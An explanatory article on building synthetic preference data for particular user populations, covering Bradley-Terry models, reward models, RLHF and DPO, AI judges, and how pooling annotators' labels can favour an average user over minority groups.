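# Constructing Synthetic Preference Data for Target User Populations

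## What is preference data, and how can a model produce it?

Preference data records which of two replies to the same request somebody judged better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to shift the model's behaviour towards replies that people like. People originally made all of these judgements, but language models now make many of them, and the result is called synthetic preference data. A developer who wants a model to suit one group of users, such as the nurses of one country or the customers of one bank, can try to generate the judgements this group would have given. How to do this depends on how training uses the judgements.

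### Comparisons and scores

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as preferred. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give a very short example in *Learning Preference Model for LLMs via Automatic Preference Data Generation*. The prompt asks for the sentence "The cake was baked by my grandmother" in the active voice. One response reads "My grandmother baked the cake", the other repeats the original, and the label marks the first as preferred. Few pairs are so easy to label. If the responses are two competent drafts of a resignation letter, one warm and one brief, the rules of grammar don't determine which one should be preferred.

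According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference data works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Developers mostly ask annotators to compare responses rather than score them out of five, because people use scales differently. An annotator who never gives a 5 and one who gives almost nothing else can still agree on which of two responses is better. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also had workers rate the harmfulness of conversations from 0 to 4, and they caution in *Constitutional AI* that each worker may have a personal way of grading.

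Comparisons lose information. A label that records only which response was preferred does not indicate whether that response was good or how much better it was than the other. Some developers therefore ask annotators to rate the strength of their preference, on a scale of up to eight points, but usually reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

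To learn from comparisons, a training method needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the probability of an annotator preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

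The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If *a* has a score of 2.0 and *b* has a score of 1.0, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. If annotators prefer *a* to *b* 73% of the time and *b* to *c* 73% of the time, the score gaps add up, so the model predicts that they prefer *a* to *c* 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. Lambert points out that measured preferences can even be circular, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. The model also gives each response one score for everyone, so disagreement between annotators appears only as a smaller gap between scores.

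### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output a score. They attach a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of a response and returns a single number. For each preference pair the model scores the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, and the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the label badly:

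$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

With the scores 2.0 and 1.0 from above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, because the model overfits if they make more. The trained reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

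Reinforcement learning puts those scores to work. The language model in training writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. This repeats over many batches of prompts. Without some restraint the language model would drift towards text unlike anything in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

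$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

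### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective has a known solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward:

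$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation also runs backwards, from probabilities to reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

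The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

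The first fraction divides the probability of the chosen response under the model in training by its probability under the reference model. The second does the same for the rejected response. The logistic function turns the difference between their logarithms, multiplied by β, into a preference probability, as it does with the difference in rewards for a reward model. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If the logarithm is later +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the difference of 5 is multiplied by 0.1 to give 0.5. The preference probability is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

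By the same arithmetic, a large β holds the model close to the reference. To reach a preference of 73%, the model needs a difference of 10 between the logarithms if β is 0.1, but only 2 if β is 0.5. Training also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. Lambert reports that DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. They remain popular because they are simple and take little compute.

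### A model as the judge

Neither loss has a term for who supplied the label. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), accordingly represents AI feedback (preference labels from a language model) by replacing P_human, the probability that a person prefers one response over another, with a stand-in, P_AI. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

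Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model write two responses to a prompt, then asked a second model, the AI judge, to choose between them in a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The question included a written principle, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to the two option letters, rather than a written answer, and rescaled them to add up to one. If the judge put 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, the label for A would be 0.75.

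A probability such as 0.73 is a soft label, whereas a hard label records only which response won. Training on a hard label keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart, while training on a soft label of 0.73 moves them toward a gap of about 1. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. When they let the judge model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities landed near 0 or 1, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. A soft label from a model measures that model's confidence rather than the share of people who prefer a response, and a group of actual readers might split quite differently.

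Bai and colleagues introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback with Constitutional AI, their method of steering a model by written principles. Their data still combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. The following year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

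The public dataset described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was the turning point for developers outside the large companies. It contains 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, each answered by four models drawn from a pool of 17. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses to a prompt at once, which made the scores comparable, and the scores yielded 340,025 pairs. Averaged over four human-labelled datasets, a reward model trained only on this data picked the response people had preferred in 66.8% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's scores therefore helped predict human choices in general, though the reward model still got about a third of them wrong.

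By 2026, AI feedback had become the usual starting point for preference data. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are synthetic, including those used for the open models Tülu 3, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. This is largely because of price. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Developers now also use AI judges during reinforcement learning, to grade responses against a list of criteria written for each prompt. Nvidia still mixes human and AI labels, and the leading companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage. They have not published how much human and AI data goes into their newest models.

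### Prompts, responses and judgements

"Synthetic" can refer to any of the three parts of a preference pair. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, went as far as possible and let the model in training produce all of them. Other datasets are synthetic only in part:

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Source of judgement |
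|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Models | Crowdworkers |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | Crowdworkers and models | Models | A model with 16 principles |
| Cui and colleagues | Six public collections | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly a model-written collection | Models | The way each response came about |
| Yin and colleagues | The model in training | The model in training | The model in training |

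Models write the responses even in ordinary human feedback, and the preference labels can be produced without a judge. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a useful answer and a useless one, or a correct answer and one with errors, and labelled each response according to which kind they had requested. When an expert checked a sample of these pairs, the supposedly better response was better in 83% of cases and about equal in 16%. Some of the ties came from prompts that did not suit the contrast, such as requests for a story, where making things up is not a fault. The SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 teams also skipped the judge, taking the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a very small model of the same family. This is a sensible way to teach competence, but it assumes that every reader would prefer the large model's answer, so the resulting data cannot represent differences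 between groups of readers.

Synthetic preference data can have varied prompts without varied preferences, as in an experiment by Yin and colleagues. They drew on a large collection of personas (written descriptions of people) and had the model write one prompt as each persona, for a total of 60,000. The model then wrote two responses to each prompt and judged them. Training on this data raised the length-adjusted win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on a standard chat benchmark from 51.1% to 69.2%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But the personas influenced only the prompts. The model judged every pair using the same instructions about relevance and quality, whichever persona the prompt came from. Neither the training data nor the evaluation used any person's preferences.

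For a target population, meaning the people whose preferences the data should represent, the judgement matters most because it determines which responses the model is trained to favour. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and that a larger set of stakeholders should revise them and adapt them to where a model will operate. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 applied a general scoring guide. Human labels record real people's judgements, but for the best-known models those people are professional annotators, who may have little in common with the users.

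Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI judges. This preference is a serious fault when the target user is a nurse reading on a phone between two patients, but it may not be a fault when the user is a student who wants every step spelled out. Whether a judge is biased therefore depends on whose choices it is supposed to predict, and P_human, the quantity that P_AI replaces, does not specify which humans.

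## Why does pooled preference data describe an average user?

Developers rarely decide which humans P_human refers to. They usually pool comparisons from many annotators, discard the annotators' names, and fit one model to all the data. When annotators disagree, training still produces a single ordering of the responses, and the rule that determines this ordering can serve some users much better than others.

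### Two groups and one label rate

Suppose a prompt has a short answer and a long one. Users in group A prefer the short answer with probability 0.9, and users in group B with probability 0.2. If 60% of the annotators belong to A, the pooled rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

Neither group has a preference of 0.62. Members of A are much surer than that, and members of B lean the other way. If only 30% of the annotators belong to A, the same calculation gives 0.41, and the long answer becomes the preferred one even though no user has changed their mind. The order flips when A's share drops below about 43%, so which answer ranks first depends on who happened to sign up for the labelling work.

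Training then magnifies the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rate of 0.62 corresponds to a score gap of 0.49. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, then by the formula behind DPO, the best possible model multiplies the odds of the short answer by exp(0.49/0.1), or about 134, and so chooses it over the long one 99% of the time. At a pooled rate of 0.41, it chooses the short answer less than 3% of the time. Either way, one group almost never gets the answer it prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model and a response with barely more than half the votes gets all of the probability.

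### Ranking by average win rate

A different problem appears with three responses. Suppose 60% of users rank them x, y, z and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. Each cell in the table gives the share of users who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

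A majority prefers x to each of the other options, but y has the highest total because every user prefers it to z. These totals are called Borda scores, after the voting rule that ranks candidates by them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda score when it has no information about differences between annotators. Such information is an example of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The ranking follows Borda score because the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a correction for a penalty on large scores. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score, regardless of which annotators preferred it.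 In the example, fitting the Bradley-Terry model without the penalty scores y 0.31 higher than x, which predicts that 58% of users prefer y to x, when only 40% do.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO and to uneven sampling in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With uneven sampling, a response's rank depends on how often it beats a rival drawn from the dataset's own mix of responses, so the choice of rivals matters even with unlimited data. To see how often this choice could change the ranking, they treated the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions as responses and estimated scores from people's answers. Changing only the mix of rivals could reorder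 the options in 306 questions and replace the winner in 136.

Whether RLHF conflicts with majority preferences also depends on how developers collect and weight the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites one proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and another that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce this.

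Borda ranking has something to be said for it. Everyone in the example ranks y first or second, whereas 40% of users rank x last. But the same rule can also pick a response that nobody much wants. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader:

| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
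| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. The long summary's large lead among users who prefer it has little effect, because a label records which summary won but not by how much. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user", the single person whose tastes would best explain everyone's labels. Pooled data describes an average user in this sense, and there may be no such person in the population.

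Annotators who follow different instructions cause the same problem as annotators with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some workers chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful reply. The model trained on both kinds of label was good at identifying the more helpful reply, but scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases.

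### How much users can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why strength of preference matters. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

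Gölz and colleagues measure losses of this kind by what they call distortion. This is the highest average value that any model could give its users, divided by the average value that the trained model gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with a score of *k* times that value. The constant *k*, the same for everyone, sets how reliably choices follow values. (They write β for *k*.) If each user supplies one comparison, then no training method can guarantee a distortion below

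$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

once the number of possible responses is large. This holds even with infinitely many users. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, *k* is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. In the worst case, users then get 43% of the average value they could have had.

Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. If *k* is 4.6, a minority user shown the special answer and another answer picks the special one 99% of the time, and a majority user picks the other one 61% of the time. These effects cancel when the data is pooled, so every comparison comes out at 50:50. On average, users value the special answer at 0.19 and each of the others at 0.08, but no amount of this data can show which answer is special. The minority's preference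 is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half.

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches the limit D. RLHF and DPO can do worse. Without a restriction on how far the model may move from the reference model, their distortion is at most D squared, or about 5.5 here. With that restriction, it can grow exponentially with *k*, and for some ways of pairing responses it has no upper bound. The exponential case relies on a dataset whose responses differ greatly from what the reference model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get when the dataset matches the reference model, which is closer to good practice.

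All of these figures are worst cases, calculated with average value as the goal. That goal requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences on one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous, and Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine preferences as a social and political question as much as a technical one.

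### Answering in proportion

Kim and colleagues propose a different goal, in which a model gives each response about as often as users rank it first. Pairwise data provides only an upper bound on these first-choice shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest head-to-head win rate. The method sets each response's probability in proportion to that win rate.

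For the three responses in the earlier example, the worst results are 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0 for z, so the model would answer with x 60% of the time, y 40% of the time, and never z. These match the first-choice shares exactly, but in general the method can miss them, because populations with different first-choice shares can produce identical pairwise data. With many responses, no method that learns only from pairwise data can guarantee every response more than a small fraction of its first-choice share.

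Making answers proportional reduces their popularity. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They divided how often each film was recommended by the share of people who ranked it first, and used the lowest ratio as the proportionality score. A score of 1 means exact proportion, and 0 means that some film with supporters was never recommended. RLHF scored 0, but its recommendations won 78% of comparisons against a film picked at random. The proportional method scored 0.49 and won 60%. The differences were much smaller in a test with a language model, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. On prompts where the simulated users differed in expertise, the method scored 0.14 and DPO scored 0.13.

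The method also has a weakness that these numbers don't capture, which is that it counts only first choices and ignores how people rank the other answers. Every user gets the same random mix, so those who rank x last still receive it in 60% of replies. Always answering with y would have spared them x. Proportional answering makes sense for a brainstorming tool, where variety is useful in itself, but a nurse who asks one question wants the answer that suits nurses rather than a chance of getting it.

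### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

A pooled rate of 0.62 can come from the mixture of groups A and B, or from a population in which everyone prefers the short answer with probability 0.62. If each person labels only one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, however many labels are collected. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit any given set of pairwise rates.

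This ambiguity can hide which response has the higher average value. Suppose A makes up 40% of the annotators. The pooled rate of choosing the short answer is then 0.48, so the long answer wins. But the score gap is 2.20 in favour of the short answer for members of A and 1.39 in favour of the long answer for members of B. Weighted by group share, the average gap is 0.05 in favour of the short answer. Adding annotators would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise. An AI judge given no information about the user has the same limitation, in addition to any biases of its own.

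Asking one user to compare the same two responses several times helps, because the share of wins indicates how strong that user's preference is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) showed that the number of repeats needed to rank models by average value grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two models. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. A naive method that estimates each user's score gap and averages the estimates can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², which quadruples when Δ halves.

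Existing datasets rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison. The theory also assumes that each repeat is an independent choice. A person who remembers their previous answer will probably give it again, so the repeat adds no information.

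### What a record of the annotator makes possible

Even a random code that links each person's labels makes it possible to separate disagreement between people from indecision within them. Suppose each annotator judges the short and long answers twice, independently. In the mixture with 60% from A, the chance that one person picks the short answer both times is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.50. If everyone had a 0.62 chance of picking the short answer each time, it would be 0.38. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct the DPO loss. The labels can come from different prompts, because a model trained on them can estimate how often one person would make both choices.

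Shirali and colleagues show that if every type of user labels every pair, DPO can learn the model with the highest average value to users from the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any DPO-like loss that reliably finds this model has to discard every pair with a disagreement. To discard less data, they suggest training one reward model per type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel the data.

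A developer with a target population in mind can use group membership more directly, by computing the pooled rate for any mix of A and B from the separate rates of 0.9 and 0.2. The mix does not have to match the annotator pool's. The developer can also choose not to combine the groups.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method learns from one comparison per user and a record of each user's groups, and produces a model whose answers depend on the user's groups. The method achieves the limit D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Small groups require more data. Reaching a given precision for a group with 5% of the users takes about twenty times as many comparisons as reaching it for the whole population.

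One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons. For the worst-served of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with group information and 1.28 with pooled Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Pooled learning raised average satisfaction across the population but left the worst-served group worse off than a random choice would have. These losses are all far below the theoretical worst case, which suggests that the bounds overstate the damage for ordinary matters of taste.

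The information missing from pooled data can be the context of a request as well as the demographics of the user. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues report that human annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and argue that missing context is part of the reason. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They had GPT-4 Turbo create pairs in which the preferred response reverses when the context changes. A reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without the context and 87% of the time with it. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so a group label reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

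### When one standard is enough

Splitting the data by group makes each estimate less precise, with no benefit if the groups agree. With 1,000 pooled labels, a rate near 0.62 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the same labels are split into ten groups of 100, the standard error for each group is about 5 points. Many apparent differences between groups would then be noise, and a model trained on them would treat users differently for no reason.

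Theory supports pooling in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if annotators differ only by random noise of the same kind for every response. Brodkey and colleagues proved that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite response. A developer may also want one standard on some matters even though users differ. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where a broadly accepted standard can matter more than individual preferences.

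Factual accuracy is the clearest example. A user who asks for the dose of a drug wants the right number, whatever their age or politics. Annotators may share a misconception, so accuracy labels should come from checking sources rather than counting votes. Because the standard is the same for everyone, labels that meet it can go into one pool.

A single response often involves both kinds of judgement. Brodkey and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different personas, which varied in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Two of the answers were factually wrong, and they were rarely any persona's favourite. Across all six answers, treating the groups separately still reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.36 to 1.07. The ratings came from a model, so they are weak evidence about real readers, but they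 suggest that a developer can reject wrong answers by one standard for all users and use group-specific judgements to choose among the correct ones.

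## Which people, prompts and response pairs should the data cover?

Before producing group-specific judgements, a developer has to decide whose preferences to represent, which prompts to use and which responses to compare. Weighting can later change how much each judgement counts, but it cannot add missing kinds of people, topics or contrasts between responses.

### Residents, users and people affected

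A target distribution is the share of each kind of person, value or preference in the target population. For a country's nurses, it might be 60% in hospitals, 25% in clinics and 15% in care homes. The shares depend on who counts as a member of the population. A developer building a chatbot for a whole country could target its residents, whom the census describes well, although many of them will never use the chatbot. Targeting current users would leave out anyone who gave up on the chatbot because its answers didn't suit them, so training on the remaining users' preferences may keep driving the same kinds of people away. Targeting expected users would include some of those people, but the developer would have to forecast the shares.

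A chatbot also affects people who never open it, such as tenants whose landlord uses it to write them letters. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) points out that people can become stakeholders in a language technology without choosing to or knowing it. But being affected may not entitle someone to a say. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) considers the owner of a for-profit prison whose business a new system would heavily affect. If only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation deserve a say in its design, the owner may not deserve one.

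Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used two of these definitions in one project at Meta. They surveyed people representative of the adult residents of five countries. For their preference dataset, Community Alignment, they instead targeted each country's generative AI users. They had no ethnicity figures for those users, so they used national figures.

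The team then had trouble recruiting the right people. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. In India 69% of the annotators were men, although the team had aimed for half. All the instructions were in English, which excluded people who couldn't read it. Even after a second round of recruitment, the team could balance only a subset of 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, and only by age, gender and ethnicity. About three quarters of the American subset had completed higher education.

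Synthetic annotators are AI judges that answer from a description of a person or from a real person's data. Developers don't have to recruit them, so they can simulate as many 70-year-olds without a degree as the target population requires, but they still have to know what that number is.

### Counting people or conversations

Each group's share also depends on whether we count people or conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how often they used language models. In late 2023, 7% said every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. If people in these three groups have 30, 4 and 1 conversations a month respectively, the daily users make up 15% of the three groups combined but have 67% of the conversations.

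The data represents the preferences of the user base if each person counts equally. Counting each conversation equally instead gives frequent users more weight, so the data represents the preferences of whoever is likely to be reading a reply. This is closer to what a company's satisfaction figures measure, but it could make a tool for occasional users worse for most of them, as when accountants who use a tax helpline all day dominate its data.

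Preference datasets often unintentionally give more weight to annotators who complete more conversations. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so training that weights all comparisons equally gives the busiest annotator almost ten times the median annotator's influence. Zhang and colleagues also note that 28 of the 115 workers behind a well-known Anthropic dataset made most of its comparisons.

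### Margins and combinations

A margin is the share of a population in each category of one attribute, such as age. A joint distribution gives the share in each combination of attributes. In both populations below, half the people are under 45 and half hold a degree, so the margins are the same, but the joint distributions are very different.

| | Population P, degree | Population P, no degree | Population Q, degree | Population Q, no degree |
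|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 45 and over | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose that graduates under 45 prefer a brief answer to a detailed one with probability 0.9, and everyone else does with probability 0.4. The brief answer then wins 60% of comparisons in P but only 45% in Q. A developer who matched only the two margins could not tell which answer should win. The combinations matter because a degree changes the preferences of younger people but not of older ones. If a degree raised the probability of preferring the brief answer by the same amount at every age, the margins would be enough to calculate the overall win rate.

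According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), large datasets such as the US Census mainly provide marginal distributions, which describe attributes separately. This is a fair description of most published tables, but statistical agencies also release microdata, which are anonymized records of individual people or households. *LLMSynthor* (2025) used American Community Survey microdata covering about 15,000 households in South Carolina to generate an artificial population that preserves the combinations of demographic, economic and household attributes. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes drawing age, gender, education, occupation, region and income together from census data, then having a language model fill in the rest of each persona. The census data support only those six attributes, and the other details reflect whatever the model associates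 with such a person.

No source covers every combination of attributes. Ten attributes with four categories each have 40 marginal shares but more than a million combinations, so even a very large survey would have no respondents for most combinations. A developer therefore has to choose a few attributes that are likely to influence the judgements.

### Demographics, values and past behaviour

The attributes need not be demographic. A developer can also describe people by what they value or by what they have chosen before.

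| Description | Typical source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Census microdata | Shares are known for whole populations | Members of a group often disagree |
| Values | Value surveys | Closer to people's reasons for choosing | General attitudes may not predict choices between replies |
| Past behaviour | Usage logs and earlier comparisons | Records actual choices | Covers only current users and the options they saw |

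*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and participants aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did. But agreement on toxicity within the groups used for training was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a group's average is a much weaker guide to any one member's ratings.

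People's answers to value surveys may not predict which chatbot responses they prefer. Answers to the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, trust and politics for decades, can distinguish one country from another. But when Zhang and colleagues studied choices between chatbot replies to everyday requests, the same value dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although people within each country differed widely. Kirk and colleagues similarly found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in a survey and the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. They suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be partly responsible.

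*MetaPersona* (2026) combines the approaches by adding three traits relevant to the task to each demographic profile. For a chatbot that gives financial advice, for example, risk tolerance may be more useful than region.

Usage logs record the choices people make in actual use, but the best-known public collections come from narrow groups. Kirk and colleagues describe the users of Chatbot Arena and similar sites as a narrow community with many coding and other practical tasks. Logs also leave out options the service never offered, so if a customer saw only long replies, the log cannot show that they would have preferred a short one.

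### Who may choose the target

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose a model for others. They repeatedly drew groups of Americans from their sample, gave each group the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other Americans liked that model. No model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the responses shown. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by groups of 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off. Someone therefore has to decide whether a small average gain justifies a worse result for non-white people.

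*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, extension, evidence and authority, each of which gives a developer a different reason to follow their judgements. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own preferences to cases it has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described their early InstructGPT models this way, and they generally turned down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the evidence role, annotators help the developer find something out. They should be experts if the developer wants to know the right dose of a drug, for example, but should resemble a community if it wants to know what that community finds offensive. In the authority role, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a small legislature does. The developer should then choose them at random and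 accept their decisions even when it disagrees.

Coyne gives two arguments for letting the company choose. A chatbot's manner affects the company's reputation, so the company has something like a property right over style. A company that makes its own choices also cannot blame its annotators when the chatbot causes harm. The argument against is that this lets a few designers make decisions that affect millions of people. Coyne therefore recommends different roles for different questions. A bank may choose its customers as the target for its chatbot's tone. But he thinks democratic input is needed on whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election, even if the winner is a matter of fact.

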